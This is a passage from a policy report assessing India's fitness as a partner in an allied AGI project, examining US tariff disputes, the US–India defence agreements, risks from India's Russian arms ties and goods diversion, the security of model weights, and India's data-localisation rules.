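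The February order supports this reading more strongly than the tariffs do. Trump justified removing the oil tariff partly by citing the ten-year defence framework. He also judged that India's security, diplomatic and economic policies had come close enough to America's, according to a summary of the order on the trade blog Textiles and Trade (2026). Defence cooperation had survived the dispute, but Trump counted it as part of what India had given in return for tariff relief. An Indian official could reasonably expect a future president to treat cooperation on AI the same way.

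Both readings are partly true, depending on who makes the decision. Officials kept routine work going where the president took little interest, but the institutions did not restrain him on matters that did interest him, such as tariffs, visas and oil. Access to frontier AI would certainly interest a president, so the tariffs are probably a better guide to how the US would handle it than the army exercise in Alaska.

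The United States also targeted its allies, which weakens the idea that India's lack of an alliance was to blame. On its list, the White House also credits leverage for agreements with Japan, South Korea, Britain and the European Union. USTR (2026) includes South Korea, a treaty ally that hosts American troops, among the economies under investigation for excess capacity. An alliance would not have spared India a tariff, but it might have spared it the oil penalty, though Turkey, a NATO member, also bought large quantities of Russian oil without facing one, which suggests that Trump had reasons particular to India.

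Indians began 2025 with an unusually favourable view of Trump. In a late 2024 poll by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, more than four in five thought his return would be good for their country. The Pew Research Center found in spring 2025 that 52 per cent had confidence in his handling of world affairs, well above the share in the typical country it surveyed. When the think tank asked again in late 2025, after the tariffs, approval had fallen considerably. These polls measured views of Trump, not of American technology, and Indians kept using American AI apps in enormous numbers. But an Indian government that wanted to accept a junior place in a US-led project would now have to defend that decision to voters who remember the tariffs.

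### Why AI access would be a harder test

The United States never threatened India's access to AI models during the dispute. The tariffs hurt particular industries but left them time to adjust by shipping early, finding other buyers or waiting for a deal. Indian banks, hospitals and armed forces would not have that time if the United States switched off a frontier model they depended on. The greater harm could make an American president more careful about cutting off access than about imposing tariffs. But the direct loss of revenue would do little to deter a president, because AI companies earn only a small share of their income in India.

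American courts would also offer less protection against a cutoff of chips or model weights. They ruled against the emergency tariffs and the visa fee within a year of each taking effect, in cases brought by American states or businesses. Export controls, the most likely legal tool for such a cutoff, are much harder to contest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the procedural law that helped defeat the visa fee, although constitutional challenges remain possible.

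Congress may become a stronger check on the president after the Democrats' sweeping victory in the November 2026 midterm elections. Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026) predicts closer scrutiny of his trade policy but no quick end to protectionism. Indian officials have reason not to rely on Congress either, since it passed the law that ended American fuel supplies to Tarapur.

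India has responded by finding other customers and writing protection into its deal with Washington. It agreed a trade pact with the European Union in January 2026, and Goyal says eight or nine more are under negotiation. The February framework lets India change its concessions if Washington later raises tariffs beyond what it promised. Such a clause works for trade because each side can withdraw benefits in small, roughly equal steps. A similar clause for AI would need something India could withhold in return, and the closest it has are the tax holiday and the permits for American data centres.

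## Could the US–India defence agreements protect shared AI secrets?

India's defence agreements with the United States could protect some of an allied AGI project's secrets on paper, but they don't cover privately owned AI models or set a standard for guarding data centres. The best known are the three "foundational agreements", which cover logistics (LEMOA), secure communications (COMCASA), and maps and other geospatial data (BECA). Two lesser-known documents are more relevant to protecting AI secrets. A 2002 agreement sets rules for classified military information, and a 2019 annex helps private companies receive it.

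### The 2002 agreement on military secrets

The General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), whose text is in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2020), sets the same rules for India and the United States when they handle each other's military secrets. Before the Pentagon sends a secret report to an Indian defence laboratory, for example, India must confirm that the recipient holds a security clearance and needs the report for official work. It must also have investigated the recipient's loyalty, honesty and associates, and high rank does not replace these checks. The report must be sent in two sealed envelopes or, if electronic, encrypted. India may not show it to another country or use it for a new purpose without written American consent. If India loses the report, or suspects that someone has copied it, it must tell the United States immediately, investigate and share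 the findings.

The agreement covers equipment and technology as well as documents, so a drive holding model weights could qualify. But the information must come from the US defence department or India's defence ministry, or be under their control. A model that OpenAI trained for its own customers would not qualify, nor would one from a project run by the US energy department. For such a model to qualify, the Pentagon would have to commission it or take control of it.

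Either government can leave the agreement with 90 days' notice, but its rules continue to protect anything already shared. This protection is adequate for documents that go out of date. But if India held a copy of the model weights, the United States could not retrieve it after a withdrawal or be sure that no other copies remained.

### Private companies

Private companies do most frontier AI work, so the 2019 Industrial Security Annex is the closest precedent for sharing it. Shukla (2021), in *US Worried About Security Leaks From India*, explains that GSOMIA covered American companies' exchanges with India's state-owned arms makers but not with private Indian firms. GSOMIA's 2002 text refers to contractors in general, so it probably already permitted sharing with private firms but lacked a working procedure for it. The text requires the receiving government to check that a contractor can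 protect the information, to grant security clearances to its premises and staff, and to inspect the site periodically.

The two governments signed the annex in December 2019. At a meeting that ended on 1 October 2021, they agreed in principle to set up a working group to align their security rules. There is no well-known public text of the annex or list of qualified companies, so it is hard to tell how many secrets have been shared under it.

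India's Department of Defence Production has a security manual for defence companies. It provides for a chief security officer and a cyber security officer, and has rules on badges, keys, visitors, photography and working late. An AI laboratory would need all of this, but it would also need strong protection against someone copying its model weights over a network.

### What the foundational agreements exchange

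LEMOA, signed in August 2016, lets the two armed forces supply each other with fuel, food, spare parts and repairs. It covers port visits, exercises, training and disaster relief, and the two sides can agree to other uses case by case. The Hindu reported that each request needs individual clearance and that neither side has to grant one. The receiving side pays in cash or in kind. Under standard American agreements of this type, the price is the same as for the supplier's own forces.

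India has used this discretion. According to *Customised Defence Agreements* (Paul, 2025), it refused to give the US military regular use of airfields in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, near the Strait of Malacca, but let an American patrol aircraft refuel there during the 2020 border crisis. In August 2022, a US Navy supply ship was the first American naval vessel repaired at an Indian shipyard. LEMOA doesn't protect secrets, but it shows that India prefers to approve cooperation one request at a time. That would suit a project that occasionally used an Indian data centre, but not one that shared model weights, because a single transfer hands over the whole model.

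COMCASA is more relevant because it governs sensitive American equipment inside Indian aircraft and ships. US policy requires such an agreement before a foreign buyer can receive American encryption equipment. India had not signed one when it bought its first P-8I patrol aircraft in 2009, so the aircraft came without the military data links Link-11 and Link-16. *The U.S.-India Defense Relationship* (Rosen and Jackson, 2017) explains that the crews could not join secure American voice networks or share a live picture of ships and aircraft with US forces during exercises.

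The two governments signed COMCASA, a ten-year agreement, in September 2018. The text is confidential, but Indian officials said they had added provisions to the standard American version and secured full access to the equipment. According to Little India's *US' Comcasa Assurance*, Washington also gave a legally binding assurance not to share India's data without its consent. That assurance lasts only as long as the agreement.

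The closest parallel to running an American model in India under American conditions is India's use of American encryption equipment. This equipment needs fresh digital keys, which the United States normally supplies for systems that connect to its own, so India has already accepted some American control over its military equipment. Belfield's chips would create a similar dependence because they would need a regularly renewed certificate. But losing a secure American link would do less harm than losing a frontier model, since a P-8I can still fly and search for submarines without the link.

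BECA, signed on 27 October 2020, is an agreement between India's defence ministry and America's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It covers maps, nautical and aeronautical charts, satellite imagery, and measurements of the Earth's shape, gravity and magnetic field, which help aircraft navigate and missiles hit their targets. Defense News' *India, US sign intel-sharing agreement amid tension with neighboring China* (2020) describes the data as classified, while Paul lists "commercial and other unclassified imagery". Both can be right, because Indian officials said at the time that most of the material would be unclassified, with safeguards for the rest. Standard American versions of the agreement forbid passing the data to third parties and do not oblige either side to supply any specific data.

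### Why negotiations took so long

The two countries negotiated GSOMIA for 15 years, and LEMOA and BECA for more than a decade each, though the United States considered all three routine. By 2015 it had logistics agreements with 88 countries. Without such an arrangement, American commanders cannot legally trade even fuel with a foreign force in peacetime. US law also requires foreign buyers to protect American military equipment about as well as the United States does.

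Indians saw the defence agreements as a step towards an alliance. Some feared that COMCASA would reveal the positions of Indian ships and aircraft to Pakistan, which also uses American equipment. A. K. Antony, defence minister from 2006 to 2014, opposed the standard version of the agreement as intrusive, according to Deccan Herald's *COMCASA sets ground for transfer of US military tech*. Left-wing parties opposed most military cooperation with Washington. In 1991, during the Gulf War, political pressure forced an Indian prime minister to stop American military aircraft from refuelling in Mumbai.

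Rosen and Jackson reply that the United States can separate the data it sends to different countries, and that nonaligned states such as Indonesia and South Africa signed similar agreements without losing their independence. Their argument about autonomy is convincing, since none of these agreements obliges India to fight or to host American troops. Their reassurance about data is weaker because India's drafts were unpublished and they had to rely on other countries' agreements, so India was reasonable to insist on its own assurance.

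In *India-U.S. Defense Partnership*, Mohan (2016) blamed the delay over LEMOA on India "as a collective". Rosen and Jackson also blame the high rank of the negotiators. A one-star American officer would normally settle an agreement like COMCASA, but with India, ministers and heads of government discussed these agreements in public, which made compromise harder. Negotiations over an AGI project would have the same problem, because no government would leave them to an officer of that rank.

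Fear of China helped end the delay. COMCASA followed a 2017 military standoff at Doklam, near Bhutan, and BECA came four months after the deaths at Galwan. The two governments also moved quickly on the industrial annex, signing it 15 months after they announced in September 2018 that they would start negotiating it.

### Intelligence on the Chinese border

Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, told senators in March 2021 that his forces had given India information and cold-weather clothing during the 2020 standoff. BECA did not yet exist in the first months of the standoff, so it cannot explain any help given then.

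The account of the 2022 clash is more detailed but less certain, because it relied on unnamed sources and the White House would not confirm it. *U.S. News & World Report* reported in March 2023 that the United States had given India satellite imagery and real-time information on Chinese positions before soldiers fought in Arunachal Pradesh, in India's north-east, that December. It said the 2020 agreement had made this possible.

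Even if the report is accurate, sharing this intelligence carried less risk than sharing a frontier model would. The location of a Chinese patrol loses most of its value within days, and India had strong reason to hide from China what it knew. Model weights could remain useful to a thief for a year or more, and many more people and machines would need access to them.

The equipment that the US sells India has also become more sensitive. India ordered four more P-8Is in 2016, and Paul reports that they have the full range of technical features. In February 2024 the US government announced that it would sell India 31 MQ-9B surveillance drones. The sale, listed in the Federal Register at $3.99 billion, included secure communications and cryptographic equipment.

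India and the US have continued to cooperate under the October 2025 defence framework. Their defence ministers reviewed progress on information sharing in October 2026 (Newsroom America, *Hegseth and India's Rajnath Singh Mark One Year of Major Defense Partnership*, 2026), and military talks the next month covered cybersecurity and advanced technology (INDIA New England News, *India, US Strengthen Military Cooperation With Focus on Cybersecurity and Advanced Technologies*, 2026). There is no well-known case of India leaking information it received under these agreements, which is encouraging, but governments often keep such breaches quiet.

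### What an AGI project would still need

| Need | What the agreements provide | Is the gap filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | GSOMIA covers them if a defence ministry owns or controls them | Partly |
| Protecting training methods | GSOMIA and the 2019 annex cover classified methods, but not a company's ordinary trade secrets | Partly |
| Securing the cluster | Each country guards its own sites, with no standard for AI | Mostly not |
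| Clearing staff | Each country investigates and clears its own people by its own standards | Partly |
| Deemed exports | Nothing | No |
| Stopping transfers to third parties | GSOMIA requires written consent from the country that supplied the information | Yes, for classified military information |
| Inspecting sites | Security officials may visit after consultation | Partly |

Limited inspection rights would be one of the hardest gaps to close. GSOMIA lets each side's security officials examine the other's procedures, but the host must approve each visit, so neither side can make surprise inspections. India also resisted American monitoring of the weapons it bought. It accepted a monitoring agreement in 2009. According to P. K. Ghosh, a retired Indian naval officer cited by Rosen and Jackson, India first obtained assurances that American inspectors would stay away from military bases. India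 might be more flexible about a civilian data centre, especially one owned by an American company.

### Indian researchers in American laboratories

A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign national. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to India, even though the code stays in the United States. The engineer's employer may need a licence, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

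The defence agreements do not exempt the project from US export licensing, but Washington could widen the licence exemptions that come with India's Strategic Trade Authorization Tier 1 (STA-1) status to cover it. That would help the project keep the Indian researchers already in American laboratories.

If the US government classified the project, security clearance would be a bigger obstacle for Indian researchers than export licences. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. A foreigner with rare expertise can get limited access, generally up to the "secret" level, if investigators can examine the past ten years of their life. Even then, they may not see anything more sensitive than the US government would release to their home country. A broader secrecy agreement with India could therefore give Indian researchers in California access to more of the project,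 even if the weights never went to India.

### How secure would an Indian site be?

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level one stops amateurs, and level two stops professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level three stops criminal gangs and many disloyal employees. Level four stops most operations by the leading state spy agencies, and level five is meant to stop their highest-priority operations. To reach the higher levels, a developer must keep very few copies of the weights, limit who and what can access them, restrict how fast data can leave the system, and hire outside experts to test its defences.

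RAND's levels measure how capable an attacker a site can withstand, which compliance with GSOMIA does not show. An Indian site could give every employee a security clearance, lock every door and encrypt every message, and still lose the model weights to a skilled state hacker. There is no well-known public assessment of any Indian data centre against RAND's levels.

India's wider record of protecting secrets is mixed. In 2019 the state nuclear power company admitted that malware had infected a computer on the administrative network at the Kudankulam nuclear plant, though it said the plant's control systems were separate. In 2023 police arrested a senior scientist at a military research laboratory and accused him of passing secrets to a Pakistani agent. But India hid its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests well enough to surprise the US government.

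American laboratories do not set a high standard either, since Belfield judged in 2024 that none had reached level three. The stronger objection is that any second site adds risk. If an American site and an Indian one each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10 per cent. India's contribution would have to justify almost doubling the risk. The United States could avoid most of this increase by keeping the weights in America and giving India remote access.

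### The Five Eyes and AUKUS

Under the 1946 British-American agreement that underlies the Five Eyes partnership, members exchange intercepted communications and codebreaking methods unless one of them asks for an exception. By contrast, India's agreements give it only the information that the United States decides to release.

AUKUS, the 2021 defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, comes closer to what an AGI project would need. Since 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to share most military technology without individual American licences. Britain and Australia first had to show that their export controls were comparable to America's. Australia passed a law making it a crime to give certain military technology to foreigners without a permit, with exceptions for its partners. India has no similar exemption from US arms-export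 rules.

Under AUKUS, even a close ally like Australia will receive the reactors for its nuclear submarines as sealed units, which it can use without opening. India could hardly expect freer access to model weights.

India and the United States could fill some of the gaps without a new treaty, because GSOMIA lets the two defence ministries add annexes. An AI annex could set a security level for data centres, name the people who may handle the weights and allow inspections at short notice. It would still not cover privately owned models unless the Pentagon took control of them.

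## How much risk do India's defence ties to Russia add?

India's defence ties to Russia would add a small risk to an allied AGI project if an American company kept the model weights at its own site, and a larger risk if India's defence ministry held them. There is no well-known case of American military technology reaching Russia through the Indian armed forces. The best-documented problem is that Indian companies have sold restricted Western goods to Russia, reportedly including servers containing AI chips.

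### How dependent is India on Russian arms?

Russia supplied 70 per cent of India's imports of major arms in 2011–15, 51 per cent in 2016–20 and 40 per cent in 2021–25, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), a fact sheet from the Swedish research institute SIPRI. France supplied 29 per cent in the latest period and Israel 15 per cent. India's total arms imports also fell slightly between the last two periods, so the volume of Russian deliveries dropped by about a quarter.

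SIPRI counts deliveries, which show what India is buying now but not what its forces already use. Published estimates of the Russian share of equipment in service range from about 60 to 85 per cent, depending on what they include.

That share falls slowly because weapons last for decades. Suppose 70 per cent of India's equipment is Russian and India replaces a fortieth of it each year. If only 40 per cent of the new equipment is Russian, the share will still be 62.5 per cent after ten years. India retired its last MiG-21 fighters in September 2025, 62 years after the first entered service. Its main fighter, the Su-30MKI, and its T-90 tanks are also Russian designs. India builds both under licence but will need some Russian parts for them for many years.

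India is turning to suppliers other than Russia for its larger new defence orders. George and colleagues list up to 140 combat aircraft from France and six submarines from Germany among its orders and plans.

### The ties that matter most

In 2018 India agreed to pay $5.43 billion for five S-400s, a Russian air-defence system whose missiles can hit aircraft up to 400 km away. Russia had delivered three before the war in Ukraine delayed the other two, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Air Defence Gets Stronger As Fourth S-400 Squadron Arrives From Russia*. The fourth arrived in May or June 2026, and the last is expected in early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *India could get its fifth S-400 system from Russia early next year* (2026). India says an S-400 shot down a Pakistani surveillance aircraft from about 300 km away in May 2025, but Pakistan denies this.

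India's defence ministry approved a further purchase of S-400s in March 2026, according to Prokerala's *Russia fulfilling obligations* (2026). By the end of August, Russia had submitted a detailed proposal for another five squadrons, according to Senjo's *Russia responds to India's S-400 tender for 5 more squadrons* (2026). A total of ten squadrons would keep India dependent on Russian support for decades, even if Russia's share of Indian arms imports kept falling.

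Work on the BrahMos supersonic cruise missile brings Indian and Russian engineers into closer contact than an ordinary purchase would. India owns 50.5 per cent of the company that makes the missile, and the rest belongs to NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile maker that the United States sanctioned in 2014.

Russia has also leased India a nuclear-powered attack submarine, which no other country has offered to do. The Indian navy operated the submarine, INS Chakra, from 2012 to 2021. India signed a contract for another in 2019 and expects it in 2028.

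India also depends on Russia for routine supplies of spare parts. Rediff's *Russia agrees to boost joint defence manufacturing in India* (2025) describes their supply as a long-standing grievance of India's armed forces. When Modi and Vladimir Putin met in New Delhi in December 2025, they agreed to encourage joint production of parts in India, with technology transfer, joint ventures and exports to "mutually friendly third countries", according to the joint statement quoted by Lokmat Times. Making parts at home would reduce Russia's leverage over India, but it would also give more Indian companies a Russian partner. In August 2026 officials from the two countries discussed cooperating on drones, aircraft engines and carbon fibre, according to Prokerala's *India, Russia to bolster ties in railways, UAVs, SJ-100 planes* (2026).

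RELOS, a logistics agreement in force since January 2026, lets Indian and Russian forces use each other's bases, ports and airfields. Each country may have up to five warships, ten aircraft and 3,000 troops on the other's territory at once, according to The Week's *India can station warships, 10 aircraft and 3,000 troops in Russia* (2026). There is no well-known report of either country coming close to these limits. The agreement lasts five years, and the two sides can extend it. The Week describes it as covering exercises, training and disaster relief, and Air Power Asia's *Unique of its kind* (2026) adds that it applies in war as well as peace. India has a similar agreement with the United States, LEMOA, so RELOS does not show that India has sided with Russia, but it does make Russian crews more likely to visit bases where India keeps American equipment.

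### Why Turkey lost the F-35 and India escaped sanctions

Turkey is the closest precedent, because it bought Russia's S-400 while it was a partner in a US-led technology project, the F-35. It joined the aircraft's development in 2002 and planned to buy 100. *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) puts Turkey's share of the industrial work at six to seven per cent, including more than 900 components.

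The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, when the first S-400 arrived. The F-35 is hard to detect because it reflects very little radar energy back to the sender. An S-400 near a Turkish F-35 base could have recorded the aircraft repeatedly, from many angles and distances. If Russian engineers servicing the system had obtained those recordings, they could have used them to make other radars better at finding F-35s. The United States acted without waiting for evidence that this had happened. The Pentagon replaced the Turkish suppliers and had largely phased out their contracts by 2022.

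In December 2020 Washington also imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency and several officials under the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 (CAATSA), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump sees no obstacle to lifting Türkiye sanctions*. The act requires the president to penalise anyone who knowingly makes a significant deal with Russia's defence industry.

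India received its first S-400 a year later. The US has never imposed CAATSA sanctions on India over the purchase, and no president has publicly granted India a waiver. The House of Representatives voted in July 2022 to urge one, but the provision did not become law.

| | Turkey | India |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with Washington | NATO ally | Partner without a defence treaty |
| American technology exposed to the S-400 | F-35s it was about to receive | No F-35s |
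| Existing weapons | Mostly Western | Mostly Russian |
| Value to Washington against China | Limited | High |
| Result | Removal from the F-35 programme, then sanctions | No sanctions and no formal waiver |

China is a likelier explanation than the F-35 for why the United States spared India sanctions. Successive administrations wanted a stronger India and had little to gain by punishing it. The F-35 explains why the United States removed Turkey from the programme, but CAATSA applies whether or not the buyer has American aircraft. India's history also helped. It had relied on Moscow for decades and was buying less from it, whereas Turkey was a NATO member adding a major Russian system to a Western arsenal. In 2018 Congress made it easier for the president to waive sanctions on countries that were reducing their dependence on Russian arms.

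India's escape from sanctions is therefore weak evidence that Washington would overlook its Russian ties in an AGI project. As a member, India would have access to the project's most sensitive technology, which would put it in a position more like Turkey's. There is some evidence that Washington might be more lenient with India, because in February 2025 Trump offered it a path to buying F-35s even though it already had S-400s. But no sale followed, so the offer never went through a security review or a vote in Congress.

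Turkey's experience also shows how hard it is to regain access to the F-35. On 1 December 2026 Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" its S-400s and would get F-35s, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. The State Department then told Newdick's publication that its position had not changed, because US law bars the transfer while Turkey possesses the S-400s. Hegseth wants to verify that they have gone, and Turkey has not announced who will take them.

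The sanctions have lasted too. In July, Trump promised to lift them (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*), but the two governments were still negotiating in early December. Before lifting them, the US president must certify that Turkey no longer controls or uses the S-400s and has promised not to buy a similar system, according to *CAATSA nedir?* (Samanyolu Haber, 2026), a Turkish news report.

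India would find it much harder than Turkey to give up its Russian S-400 air defence systems. Turkey can call on NATO for help with air defence, but India has no ally that would replace its S-400s, and it expects to need them against China and Pakistan. If the US Congress made giving them up a condition of joining an AGI project, India would almost certainly stay out.

### Russian technicians near American equipment

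Russian specialists visit India to assemble equipment, repair it and train crews. India also keeps American-made and Russian-made aircraft at some of the same bases. The naval airfield in Goa, for example, has hosted American P-8I patrol aircraft and Russian MiG-29K fighters. A visiting technician could photograph an American aircraft, record its radio signals or talk to the people who maintain it.

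There is no well-known case of Russia gaining access to US technology through India. The best-known allegation concerns American access to Russian equipment. In 2017 the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that India had let American officers aboard INS Chakra, a submarine leased from Russia. India's navy chief denied it.

### Espionage

Soviet intelligence was very active in India during the Cold War. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected to Britain in 1992, brought notes describing paid sources in the Indian government and press. The notes are his own copies of KGB files, and Indian politicians have disputed them. They are still the most detailed public evidence of how far Moscow penetrated the Indian state.

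There is no similarly well-documented recent case of Russia using an Indian defence contact to steal American technology. Arms contracts give Russian intelligence officers more chances to meet Indian officials and engineers, but Russia can recruit spies without such contracts. In December 2022 German police arrested an officer of Germany's foreign intelligence service on suspicion of passing secrets to Russia. India's arms purchases therefore account for only part of the danger of Russian espionage in India.

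### Pressure through spare parts

If Russia opposed the AGI project, it could try to influence India's decision on joining by delaying parts for Indian fighters, tanks or air defences. Even a short delay would be alarming during a crisis with Pakistan or China.

Russia has used its position to raise prices. In 2004 it agreed to refit an old Soviet aircraft carrier for India for a little under $1 billion. After work had begun it demanded far more, and India eventually paid about $2.3 billion for a ship that arrived five years late. In 2023 the Indian Air Force told parliament that Russia would miss a major delivery because of the war in Ukraine. But there is no well-known case of Russia withholding parts to force a political decision on India.

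Russia may be able to influence India without threatening it, because India needs Russian parts for its military equipment and so has a reason to avoid offending Moscow. This probably contributed to India's abstentions in UN votes on Ukraine.

Russia could also lose almost half its arms exports if it used this leverage and cut India off. George and colleagues find that India took 48 per cent of Russia's arms exports in 2021–25, and their figures imply a share of about 23 per cent in the previous five years. The share rose because Russia lost sales elsewhere, especially in Algeria, China and Egypt.

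### Diversion of controlled goods

The evidence is much stronger for diversion, in which a company buys restricted goods for one country and sends them to another. In 2025 Sanjay Kaushik, an Indian businessman, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to export aircraft parts illegally to Russia. He and his partners had claimed that a navigation and flight-control device was for an Indian company. In October 2024 the United States also sanctioned 19 Indian companies that it accused of supplying Russia with items such as electronics and aircraft parts.

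In the most relevant case for AI, Bloomberg reported that month that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024, worth about $300 million according to trade records. A server of that type normally holds eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained almost 9,000. That is about 20 times the estimated number in the smuggled shipments to Hong Kong and China that C4ADS traced.

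India's foreign ministry responded to the October sanctions by saying that the companies had not broken Indian law. India does not recognise sanctions that the United States imposes on its own authority, so Indian police may have no legal basis for stopping a shipment that Washington considers dangerous. This legal gap is a bigger problem for an AGI project than a few dishonest traders. A project would need India to change its rules or accept American checks on who receives its chips.

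### Does the risk carry over to AI?

Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 programme mainly because Russia could have used Turkey's S-400 air defence system to collect intelligence on the aircraft. That concern does not apply to model weights, because an S-400's radar cannot collect information about a language model in a data centre. If an American company kept the weights in an encrypted system at Visakhapatnam, a Russian crew servicing air defences elsewhere in India would have no better access to them than a hacker in Moscow.

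People and computer networks can still connect India's Russian defence work to the shared model. For example, a defence ministry might put the same official in charge of Russian missile contracts and military uses of the model. A Russian intelligence officer who met the official through the missile work could then ask about the model. Or a contractor might plug a laptop supplied for maintaining Russian equipment into an office network, where malware could steal the password of someone who tests the model. Either route could give an attacker a starting point, though not direct access to the weights.

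Protecting the weights under GSOMIA, the 2002 secrecy agreement, would make this problem worse because it would probably involve India's defence ministry more deeply in the project, and that ministry has the most contact with Russian suppliers. Under a commercial arrangement, the weights would be further from those suppliers but not covered by GSOMIA.

Diversion is the risk that would carry over most easily to an AGI project. If an Indian company resold access to the model, a Russian weapons designer could use it without stealing the weights, and customs officers would have no shipment to inspect. An American company running the model could watch for suspicious use and close the account, but it could do neither once India held its own copy.

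### India's record of keeping secrets apart

India's best answer is that it has handled Russian and American military technology for years without any public case of one supplier's secrets reaching the other through its armed forces. The United States delivered the first P-8I patrol aircraft in 2013, while India was operating a Russian nuclear submarine. Both suppliers had reason to look for leaks, and both agreed to sell India more. India also has a strong interest in protecting both countries' secrets, because either could stop selling to it if it discovered a serious leak.

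This record deserves some weight, but it comes from cases in which secrets were easier to protect. The American aircraft and the Russian submarine had separate crews and maintenance teams. Washington also limited the sensitive technology it gave India, for instance by leaving military data links out of the first P-8Is.

India could strengthen its case for membership by keeping anyone who works with Russian arms suppliers off the project. That would exclude many of its defence scientists but few of the engineers in Bengaluru's AI companies, whom the project would mostly want.

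## Would India's data and AI rules obstruct a joint project?

India's current data rules would obstruct very little of an allied AGI project. India has no general ban on sending data abroad. Its strictest rules cover payment records, telecom networks, government data and detailed maps, most of which the project could do without. The bigger risk comes from powers the government has taken but not yet used. One applies to personal data that reaches a foreign state or a body under its control, which could include a US-led project.

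### The retreat from a general rule

Data localization rules require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. India came close to applying them to all personal data. In July 2018 a committee led by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, drafted a privacy bill that would have required companies to keep at least one copy of all personal data in India and to process "critical" data, which the government would define later, only on Indian servers. According to Padmanabhan's *Clouded with uncertainty*, a separate panel on cloud computing wanted companies to store all data generated in India within the country.

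The government's own bill of December 2019 was narrower. It let ordinary personal data leave India freely, but sensitive data such as health and financial records could leave only with explicit consent and if a copy stayed in India. Foreign companies still objected to the storage rules, as Chakraborty and Alawadhi reported. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and then proposed allowing transfers only to countries it approved. Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel and Paytm reportedly opposed even this and wanted Indians' data to stay in India, according to Business Standard's *Personal data*.

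Parliament's 2023 act allows personal data to go to any country that the government has not specifically restricted. In *Data localisation is not a binary question*, a lawyer's guide from August 2026, Tampi advises companies outside finance that they face no blanket localization requirement.

### What each rule covers

| Rule | Data covered | May copies leave India? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank payment order | Full details of payments | Briefly, for processing; longer for cross-border payments | October 2018 |
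| Personal data act and rules | Digital personal data that people have not made public | Yes, unless the government restricts the country or the data | May 2027 |
| Telecom network rules | Network systems, data and logs of newly authorised companies | No | July 2026 |
| Government cloud terms | Departments' data held by approved suppliers | No | In force, with stricter terms planned |
| Map guidelines | Data finer than 1 metre horizontally or 3 metres vertically | No | February 2021 |

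The payment order is the best test of whether India enforces such rules. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) gave payment companies six months to store all their payment data only in India, so that the bank would have "unfettered supervisory access". Later guidance of the same title allows companies to process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy within 24 hours or one business day, whichever is sooner. In 2021 the bank stopped American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking new Indian customers because they had not complied. It lifted the last of these bans in August 2022.

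The Government of India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* leaves stricter rules like the payment order in place. It also lets the government designate a company as a "significant data fiduciary", based on factors such as the amount and sensitivity of the personal data it handles and the risk to national security. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* let the government, on a committee's advice, require these companies to keep specified personal data in India, along with records of how the data move.

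S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said localization would affect only specific categories of data (Agrawal 2025, *Data localisation key in draft rules*). But the rules do not limit which categories the government may choose, so a foreign partner would have to rely on officials' restraint.

In January 2026 the ministry proposed bringing the transfer and committee rules into force immediately, according to Takshashila Institution's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026). As of September, the main rules were still due to take effect on 13 May 2027 (Sharma, *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*). Until then, older rules allow companies to send sensitive data abroad if the recipient protects it equally well and either the person consents or a contract requires the transfer (Chambers and Partners, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, 2025).

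The Data Protection Board, which will enforce the act, still had no chair or members in mid-November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Enforcement may therefore start slowly, but the government could still issue a localization order because that power belongs to ministers rather than the board.

The telecom rules of July 2026 are the strictest. They cover new infrastructure companies, internet exchanges, satellite gateways and providers of cloud-hosted telecom networks. These companies must store their network data in India, and "no copies" may leave, according to HDFC Sky's *Govt Bars Communication Infra Providers From Sharing Data Outside India* (2026). Officials may inspect their sites, without notice if they consider it urgent. The rule presumably applies only to the networks' own operating data,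 because a ban on sending users' traffic abroad would cut India off from foreign websites. An AI laboratory would have to comply only if it also ran such a network.

The IT ministry has long required its approved cloud suppliers, which include Amazon and Microsoft, to keep government departments' data in India. *India Secures Government Data* (2026), from the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam, reports a plan to move this data off foreign servers and cloud services and put it fully under Indian control. That could exclude American suppliers even from data centres in India. The map guidelines already reserve the most detailed mapping for Indian companies. A foreign company can license the resulting data to serve customers in India, but may not pass it through its own servers.

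### Why India wants data at home, and why Washington objects

Police access is one of India's oldest reasons for localization. American law generally stops American companies from giving the contents of messages directly to foreign police, so Indian investigators must use a treaty process that often takes many months. Storing the data in Mumbai does not solve this problem if an American company still controls it. Zerodha's *India's data fortress is a maze of conflicts* points out that under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, American investigators can demand data from American companies wherever they store it. The same law lets friendly governments sign agreements with the US that allow them to request data directly from these companies. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, but India has not. An agreement would probably help Indian police more than local storage does.

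The economic reasons for keeping data in India are bargaining power and industrial policy. The Srikrishna committee argued that local data would help India build an AI industry. Indian telecom groups that own data centres would also gain customers.

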